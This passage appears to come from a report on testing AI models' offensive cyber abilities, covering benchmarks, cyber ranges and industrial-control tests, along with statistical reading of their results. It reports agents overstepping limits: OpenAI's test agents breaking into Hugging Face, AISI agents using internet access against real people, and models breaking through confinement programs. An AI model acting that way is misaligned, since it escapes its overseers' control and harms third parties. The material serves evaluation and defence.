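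The same critique suggests that cyber misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for models available only through a developer's service. Small incidents would probably come to light before large ones, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating some risk below the Critical level, but recent experience has weakened it. Victims often take weeks to disclose an attack, copies of ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

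### Developers as their own graders

OpenAI's process for assessing Astra does not inspire much confidence, because the company was judging its own work. It wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra met the definition. It then decided that its own safeguards were sufficient for release. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders accepted it.

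Astra is an awkward example for critics, though, because OpenAI gave it the worst available rating and delayed parts of its development and release. Some larger training runs for future versions also stayed on hold until August 28, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. The government test in December supported the rating, and a company that was only advertising would have had little reason to stop its own training runs. Calling a model too dangerous to release normally may still be good advertising, particularly to customers who buy security software.

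A developer that rates its model's cyber ability too low is more worrying than one that rates it too high, because the public might never find out. Outside testing helps only if the testers get access and can publish what they find. AISI published its results three months after Astra's release, too late to affect the decision. Irregular tested the model earlier, but it works for the developers, and OpenAI reported Irregular's findings. No outside body has the authority to overrule a company's rating before release.

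Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework the same month it found that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Some of these changes are surely improvements, since the old documents described much weaker models. But limits constrain a company less if it can rewrite them as it approaches them. California addresses this partly by requiring disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published framework must release the new version within 30 days and give its reasons, and it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own rules. The embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

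## Testing single skills, from security puzzles to unknown flaws

Much of the evidence behind a rating like Astra's comes from tests of one skill at a time. These tests are useful for comparing models because they are easy to repeat and fairly easy to score. They range from exam questions to searches for previously unknown flaws, and testers have moved toward harder tests as models mastered the easier ones.

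### Questions and puzzles

The earliest tests were multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. With four options, guessing earns a score of about 25 percent. A question might ask which protocol a certain kind of PLC uses, which is closest to the reconnaissance stage of a real attack. A low score was good evidence that an early model could not help an attacker much, but a high score means little because people can look up facts and still be unable to act on them.

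A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle. The model receives tools and access to a small system, such as a website, with a deliberate weakness. It succeeds if it recovers a hidden string, the flag, which it should be able to reach only by exploiting that weakness. A program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. Each puzzle represents one step of an intrusion, such as breaking into a server or gaining higher privileges.

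Britain's AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, the easiest for technical people without security training and the hardest for experts. No model could solve an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Developers have released several stronger models since then. OpenAI has retired its own set of puzzles because its models had nearly mastered them.

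Avoiding detection seems to be an exception to this rapid progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once. It succeeded on every attempt at the tasks on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Its average success rate on evasion was 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion was a relative strength of Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, though on a different set of puzzles.

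Puzzles are easier than real targets in one important way, because each puzzle is guaranteed to contain a weakness that somebody put there.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

The next kind of test uses flaws that researchers have already found in real programs. CyberGym has 1,507 of them, all in open-source software. The model receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on its first try in 83 percent of the tasks, compared with 67 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card.

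Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. In an office, this is usually a nuisance, and an attacker who wants a foothold must do more. At a plant, a crash may be enough to stop a process, as the ping sweep accidents showed.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description, the patch that fixed it, and standard programming tools, but no example of an attack. Graders check for 16 milestones, which run from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A model that reaches the final milestone in any of five attempts earns full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, it earns the share of milestones it reached.

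Partial credit makes the score easy to misread. A model that fully exploits 20 of the 41 flaws and reaches eight milestones on each of the other 21 would score 74 percent, or (20 + 21 × 0.5) / 41, although it has built working exploits for fewer than half. But the milestones also show where models get stuck. Anthropic found that every model it tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 got any further into V8's defenses.

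ExploitGym is stricter. It has 869 known flaws, including 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each one, the model receives the code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. To get credit, it must run its own code on a separate target machine and retrieve a flag, and a second AI agent must confirm that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI has said that its agents were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face. The company now uses a version that keeps the test environment offline.

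The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests and several harder ones. The scores are OpenAI's and come from OpenAI, Irregular and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI measured its highest scores without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | 78.5% |
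| ExploitBench, recent flaws | The same for 20 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build exploits for 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, on the first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browsers' engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through 22 programs like those that confine OpenAI's own models | 45.5% | 4.5% |
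| FrontierCyber | Reach 226 security objectives on real systems | 38% | 15% |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates its skill. OpenAI suspects contamination, meaning that the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published V8 flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built the second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra's score fell to 39 percent, though it also discovered and used two zero-days.

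Contamination may not explain the whole drop. The original test counts the best of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of successful code execution. If that rate counts each attempt separately and attempts succeed independently, a 39 percent rate would mean a 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92 percent, chance of at least one success in five attempts.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. Sol solved 55.9 percent of SRE-Bench on its first attempt, so four independent attempts would have solved about 96 percent. Its four attempts solved only 68.7 percent, presumably because it kept failing on the same programs. More attempts help a model much less when some targets are beyond its ability.

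SRE-Bench may be the most relevant of these tests to plant equipment, because much plant software is closed-source. The model receives compiled programs, including firmware (the software built into devices), without their source code and must meet six objectives for each. The programs come from 19 originals that the test's builders wrote privately, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Astra solved 99.2 percent within four attempts. Keeping source code secret therefore looks like weak protection against a model like this, although breaking into a program takes more than understanding it.

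Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other tests, one of them on the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

The result for Opus 5 itself, which noze lists at 22 percent on ExploitGym, may be more significant because Anthropic did not specifically train that model for cyber tasks. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. If Anthropic is right, developers that make their models better at programming will probably also make them better at hacking.

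### Searching for unknown flaws

SEC-bench Pro comes close to testing the search for zero-days. It uses 183 known flaws in the engines of Chrome and Firefox, and the model has to find each flaw and write an input that proves it exists. OpenAI found that the public grading program could not always determine whether a model had found the right flaw, so it added an AI agent to check.

In Sandbox Bench, all but one of the 22 flaws are zero-days. The model receives the source code of programs similar to those OpenAI uses to confine its models and has to recover a flag protected by each one. Astra recovered ten flags and Sol recovered one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs alone, but the result suggests testers will need stronger barriers for each new generation of models.

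OpenAI's expert-led search, which contributed to Astra's Critical rating, had no list of flaws to check against. Astra received the source code of a browser and an operating system, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. To succeed, it had to produce a working exploit that the experts could confirm. It produced one for the browser after 29 hours, but the experts noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that release.

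The operating system exploit took less than 12 hours. It gives full control of a computer to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, so a real attacker would use it after gaining that initial access. OpenAI mentions several evaluations of this kind but describes only these two, so outsiders cannot work out how often Astra fails. Two successes are not enough to predict how it would perform against a product it has not tried.

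### Time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the model takes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

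To get such a figure, testers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. A standard choice is the logistic curve, which can be written as

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the expert's time for a task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how sharply its success falls off as tasks get longer. Fitting means choosing the h and b that make the observed results most likely. Suppose that h is 64 minutes and b is 1. On a 16-minute task, the odds are 64 / 16, or 4 to 1, which is an 80 percent chance. On a four-hour task, the chance is only 21 percent. This invented model has a horizon of 64 minutes at 50 percent success and 16 minutes at 80 percent.

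AISI then fits an exponential trend through the best models over time. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A horizon that starts at 16 minutes would, after m months, reach

16 × 2^(m / 4.7) minutes

After 14.1 months there have been three doublings, so the horizon is 16 × 8, or 128 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months, which would give only 54 minutes after the same period. Leaving single models out of the data puts the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which gives 113 to 174 minutes. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast.

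Models overtook it within months anyway. By May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Each takes an expert at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the remaining one when AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could use.

A curve can locate a model's limit only if the model sometimes fails. Suppose for simplicity that there are six 12-hour tasks, that the model tries each one once, and that b is still 1. A model with an h of 100 hours would solve all six about half the time, and one with an h of 1,000 hours would do so about 93 percent of the time. A perfect score would be unsurprising for either model, even though the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

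AISI was already restricting the models with a tight text limit and a simple scaffold so that they would fail often enough to measure. Without the text limit, it could not calculate a horizon at all. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to design them and pay experts to spend days solving them. AISI had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

The same thing has happened with ordinary software work. In June, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that also measures time horizons, gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR did see the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in open-ended research, weaknesses that the tasks did not measure well.

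### Saturation and the move to real systems

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Tests now saturate quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic still reported Cybench and CyberGym results in its system card for Mythos Preview. In July, it reported five tests for Opus 5, including ExploitBench but neither of the earlier two. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was claiming that its model had saturated ExploitBench too.

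David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. He said his company's agents beat all of them within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so he has a reason to belittle free alternatives, and "useless" goes too far. Saturated tests can still compare smaller models and confirm that a model has reached a certain level, such as when a cheap open-weight model has caught up with what Mythos Preview could do in April. But they cannot show how far the strongest models have gone beyond the tests' upper limit.

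Irregular responded by building a test from real products. Its *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on phones, routers, databases and online services that have no planted flaws and keep their normal defenses wherever the setup allows. The model receives a fixed starting position and an objective, such as reading the contacts on a phone, and must work out how to achieve it. It proves success by recovering a hidden value.

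Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial success. For instance, a web page should not be able to tell which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning during a browser challenge, the model has probably got past one of the browser's protections.

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The successes included a zero-day in a widely used database program that let the model run commands on the server. Another zero-day was in a browser engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser.

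The difficulty of a challenge based on a real system is hard to judge. Irregular predicts it in advance from factors such as the system's complexity and how closely experts have already examined it. Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones. Sol did slightly better on Hard (17 percent) than on Easy (14 percent). The predictions were evidently rough, and Irregular advises reading results across the whole set rather than from any single challenge.

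Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite. A puzzle with a planted flaw always has a solution, but a real phone may not have one that anybody could find in the time allowed, so failure on an Elite challenge may be due more to the phone than to the model's limits.

The test also changes as vendors release new versions and fix the flaws that models find. Irregular therefore freezes a dated snapshot of the challenges and compares only models that ran on the same snapshot at the same time. An assessor can use FrontierCyber to say that Astra was well ahead of Sol when Irregular tested them, but it would be a mistake to compare Astra's 38 percent with another model's score from next spring.

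### What high scores mean for infrastructure

Tests on known flaws probably matter more to a water works than tests on zero-days, although the thresholds put most weight on zero-days. In ExploitBench, the model starts from a published patch, as an attacker could while the imaginary water works waits for its next planned outage to install it. Suppose the outage is 200 days away and a skilled attacker used to need 30 days to build an exploit. The works was then exposed for 170 days. If a model can build the exploit in one day, the exposure rises to 199 days, an increase of 17 percent. An office that patches within 14 days goes from no exposure to up to 13 days.

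Faster exploits therefore matter most to organizations that used to patch in time. For those that patch slowly, like the water works, the cost of an attack may matter more than its speed. Irregular estimates that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol, assuming the same price per token. If costs keep falling like that, even obscure products that only a few utilities use will become worth attacking.

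A working exploit may still fail against a real target. Irregular points out that the faulty code may not run under the owner's configuration, or the attacker's input may never reach it. For example, an exploit for the water works' remote-login server does nothing if the flaw is in a feature the utility has turned off.

Most targets in these tests are also ordinary computer software. All 61 flaws in the two versions of ExploitBench are in Chrome's engine, as are 181 of those in ExploitGym. A high score, like a Critical rating, is therefore much better evidence that a model could break into a utility's office computers than that it could damage the plant.

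Mistakes also matter less in these tests than in a real attack. A failed exploit often crashes its target, and in a test the model can start again, but at a plant the crash might reveal the intruder.

Slater told Axios that testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. That is a fair criticism of single-skill tests, but it doesn't mean that models with middling scores are safe. A model that can't solve any task in ExploitGym can still try weak passwords at hundreds of utilities.

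## Testing whole attacks on simulated company networks

An intruder has to use many separate skills in sequence to take over a company's network, which AISI notes takes human experts hours, days or even weeks. In a cyber range, which simulates such a network, a model has to carry out the whole sequence.

The best-known ranges simulate offices rather than plants, but they still matter for infrastructure. Attackers in Ukraine in 2015 reached the control networks through office networks, and Colonial Pipeline stopped operating after losing only its office systems. A model that can take over an office network by itself could interrupt some services directly and get an attacker part of the way to interrupting others.

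### Why long attacks are hard

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, the model finishes with probability 0.95³², or about 19 percent. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 72 percent of the time. A small difference in reliability that barely changes a model's score on puzzles can therefore determine whether it usually completes a whole attack.

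Most failures don't end an attack, though. If the model detects each failure and gets a second, independent try, its chance of success at each step rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and its chance of finishing the attack rises from 19 to 92 percent. A model's result on a range therefore depends heavily on whether it detects failures and tries something else.

The steps also depend on each other. A password that the model finds early may open a server many hours later, so the model has to remember it and recognize where to use it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes this as orchestrating an attack across connected systems, which separate puzzles do not require. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier tests start the model at a service known to be vulnerable. On a real network, an intruder first has to find which machines are worth attacking.

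### How testers build, run and score a range

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). Experts built the machines and their flaws so that each successful step opens the way to the next. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to reach a protected database. The test therefore leaves out the attacker's first problem, getting into the network.

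Testers give the model a goal, a scaffold with hacking tools, and a token budget, usually 100 million tokens for this range. They run the same model several times because its choices vary each time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one such run at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

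The two usual scores are the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end. The step count helps compare models that never finish, but can make them look closer to finishing than they are. In the best run before April 2026, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, though AISI's later posts put the whole attack at about 20 hours. The step count also doesn't distinguish a model that stalled because it lacked the skill for a step from one that had lost track of its plan.

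Testers also have to keep the model inside the range, which has proved difficult. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents used that access to take action against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the end of September, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The limits are worth having, though an agent that cannot look things up freely may do slightly worse than a criminal's.

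### The Last Ones

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Models also got further with more tokens, which an attacker can buy without needing any extra skill. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were leveling off.

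By the end of March 2026, no public model had completed the scenario. Woodward and Rogoyski cite findings by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that models did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program works). The models also struggled to manage several processes at once. Both weaknesses looked like serious obstacles at the time.

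About a week later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. This version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial systems.

The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in the spring that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. In a May post, AISI reported 3 of 10 and didn't explain the change. It may have repeated the test or rescored a run. AISI's own later figure is the better one to use, and the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

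### How much ten runs can show

Three completions in ten runs suggest a success rate of 30 percent, but a model with a true rate of 20 or 50 percent could easily produce the same result. A Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The 95 percent interval contains every rate p for which

|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

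where x is the number of completions and n is the number of runs. The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves the observed share away from p. If the observed share follows a bell curve, about 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of p.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate in April could have been anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. This interval contains every rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 0.30. At p = 0.11, the standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 10), or 0.099, so the allowed distance is 0.194. The actual distance is 0.19, so 11 percent is just inside the interval. At p = 0.10, the allowed distance is 0.186 and the actual distance is 0.20, so 10 percent is outside. The same check gives 60 percent for the upper end.

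The interval for 6 of 10 runs is 31 to 83 percent, which overlaps considerably with the interval for 3 of 10, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. But AISI also found that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do.

More runs on The Last Ones would narrow these intervals, but they would not show how well a model would attack a company with different software and security mistakes.

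### An open-weight model completes the range

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before Moonshot was due to release the model's parameters for anyone to download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average. The most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them finished in 6 or 7 of 10 runs. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

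Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent. An attacker may not need a high rate, though. If the true rate is 10 percent, 22 independent attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated failures at one company might alert its defenders, but the attacker could target 22 companies once each.

How far behind Kimi K3 was depends on the measure. Mythos Preview had first completed the range about three months earlier, but Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is closer to the 16 reached by Opus 4.6, which came out about five months before Kimi K3. The average is probably the better guide because it uses all ten runs, while the date of first completion depends on a single lucky or unlucky run. AISI had found a similar gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model before Kimi K3.

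Kimi K3 failed to build a complete exploit for any of the 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine that make up ExploitBench, while the most capable models did so for about 20. It could still take over the simulated company in The Last Ones once in ten tries, because that network is weakly defended and contains a deliberate route to the goal. Many small utilities are also weakly defended, so a threshold based on zero-days could miss the risk from a model like Kimi K3.

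### Ranges with decoys and defenses

The Last Ones has no defensive software and nobody watching for intruders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues built at Fudan University in Shanghai, adds some of these obstacles. It is also public, which lets other researchers repeat the tests but raises the risk that models have already seen them in training.

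It has two parts. In the first, a model looks for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, which are a common way into a company. In the second, the model starts from an entry point and tries to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. Some of the networks have antivirus software, a simulated operator who reacts to suspicious behavior, or honeypots, which are decoy machines that a legitimate user has no reason to touch.

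The researchers tested six combinations of model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best, solving 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the network tasks when given only a starting address. With more concrete hints, such as which flaws to use, it solved 33.0 and 46.3 percent. The hints doubled its score on the web tasks, so finding the weak point was evidently a large part of the difficulty there, but the model still failed two-thirds of those tasks with the hints.

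The agents sometimes rewrote their attack code to get past a machine's defenses. They also found flaws that the researchers had not planned to test, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a program for working with AI image models. However, they entered honeypots (decoy systems), left signs that could alert defenders, and produced results that varied between runs. The researchers concluded that these systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. This conclusion was fair for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

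GPT-5.5 scored 31.7 percent on AgentCyberRange, which gives credit for individual tasks. Each of its 3 completions of The Last Ones required all 32 steps, so the two results don't show that the ranges are about equally hard.

Developers also have their models attempt network attacks before release, partly through contractors such as Irregular. Irregular's short network-attack tasks no longer separate the strongest models well, because GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent, close to GPT-6 Astra's perfect score. Its longer scenarios were more informative, and Astra solved one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Smaller developers use ranges as well. In *CAIBench*, the specialized security model alias1 completed half of the range challenges, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

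### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the AISI range whose results supported GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders planted no route to the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The work took five months.

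The company has separate systems of accounts and permissions for corporate staff, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The model started with a computer on the network and no passwords. Its task was to gain control of the research department's Windows systems and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. It received no advice on how to do this.

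GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

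The table lists the completed attacks on both AISI ranges, with Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
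| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

When every run succeeds, the lower end of the interval is n / (n + 3.84), where n is the number of runs. For 12 runs, that is 12 / 15.84, or 76 percent. A model with a true success rate of 76 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 4 percent of the time. Twelve perfect runs therefore rule out the kind of unreliability Mythos Preview showed in April, but they don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails on this network. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower its interval only to 65–99 percent.

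GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about eleven weeks earlier, had medians of 42.6 hours and $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, an attacker could make 100 attempts for $16,800. That is little money for a criminal group, but attacks on real networks would take more or less work.

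How the models succeeded may matter more than the price. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, Windows internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Because Zero Energy was new and private, the models are very unlikely to have learned its solution in training.

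### How realistic Zero Energy was

The most serious flaw in the test was a mistake in the router's settings. The attacker was supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inward, but the mistake let the model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach the protected services directly, as Zorz explains. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a well-protected network once they can reach its internal systems, but weaker evidence that they could get that far from outside. The shortcut did not make the range easy, since Sol presumably had it too and failed every attempt.

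AISI also switched off a set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which makes it harder for an intruder to steal the passwords stored on a machine. These protections did not work well inside the range's virtual machines. During the November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the systems also lacked any patches issued from September onward. Many companies take longer than two months to install patches, so the missing patches seem a smaller problem than the disabled protections.

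AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. The test may still have understated the danger. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Zero Energy is small and keeps all its systems on its own premises, while most organizations now rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. It has no employees who might open a bad attachment, and no forgotten old servers. The range is therefore easier to attack than a real company in some ways and harder in others. An intruder at an old utility would probably find more neglected machines than the models did, but would also have to make sense of a larger and messier network.

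The network also had no person or AI to investigate alerts or disconnect the intruder, only security software that ran automatically. The median run took 15 hours, so a large power company with staff on watch around the clock would have had a chance to stop it, if the model did something noticeable and someone recognized it. Zero Energy is therefore a poor guide to how these models would do against such a company. It is more realistic for the imaginary water works, where an alert at night would probably wait until the manager came in the next morning.

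## Testing attacks on industrial control systems

A model that takes over Zero Energy controls the Windows systems of a fictional research company, but it would still have much more to do before it could control a pump or a circuit breaker. Far fewer tests extend to an industrial plant's control systems, and most of those that do come from governments, laboratories and security firms rather than the developers.

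### Cooling Tower

AISI built an industrial range called Cooling Tower to go with The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, it simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of technology that runs power plants and factories. The attacker starts with network access and must get through ordinary IT systems before reaching the control system.

Early results were poor. Among the models AISI tested up to February 2026, the most recent completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. Even so, these recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably.

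GPT-5.5 and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range. AISI found that Mythos Preview got stuck on the IT sections, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same of GPT-5.5. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these failures about how much either model knows about industrial equipment or how well it could attack a control system.

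In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, the first completions by any model. AISI did not explain what had changed. The earlier version had stopped at the IT steps, so the improvement probably came mainly from better IT skills. A completed run also includes the industrial steps, so the newer version can evidently do those at least sometimes.

The number of completions does not show how hard the industrial steps were. The chance of finishing is

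P(finish) = P(reach the control system) × P(finish, once there)

If the three runs that finished were the only ones to reach the control system, the industrial part may have been easy, but if nine runs reached it, that part stopped two-thirds of them. AISI could settle how hard the industrial part was by publishing how far each run got, or by starting some runs inside the control network. PLCBench takes the second approach, giving agents access to a PLC from the start.

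### Attack plans without an attack

The industrial security firm Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. They gave the model information about a potential target and an objective, and the model had to work out the steps to reach it.

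Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, the strongest foreign one reached 36.2 percent and the strongest American one reached 5.2 percent.

These differences are too large to be due to chance. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, which gives a score near 30 percent a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The margin would be wider if many attempts repeated the same few scenarios, but still far too small to explain the gap between scores near 30 percent and 90 percent.

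Surprisingly, an open-weight model beat three frontier models. Those three may have refused some of the requests, which would lower their scores even if they could do the tasks. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check for refusals or compare the scores with the same models' results on office networks.

A plan also falls far short of an executed attack. Frenos supplied the information about the target, whereas the intruders at the smaller Polish heat and power plant spent a week gathering theirs. A plan that looks correct can still fail because a valve sticks or an operator intervenes. However, Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that the scaffold was fairly simple and that a better one could have helped the models.

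Frenos sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, though it published the low scores along with the high ones. Its study is decent evidence that some models can apply general industrial knowledge to a described target, but weak evidence about how often the resulting attacks would work.

### Tests on laboratory equipment

In a test that Townsend reported in October 2026, Booz Allen had AI models carry out attacks rather than only plan them. In the company's isolated industrial laboratory, the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. They also adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

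This is probably the best public evidence that agents can operate plant equipment they have not seen before. Sixteen minutes would also give a utility very little time to respond. But moving equipment does not necessarily interrupt a service, since an operator may be able to move it back.

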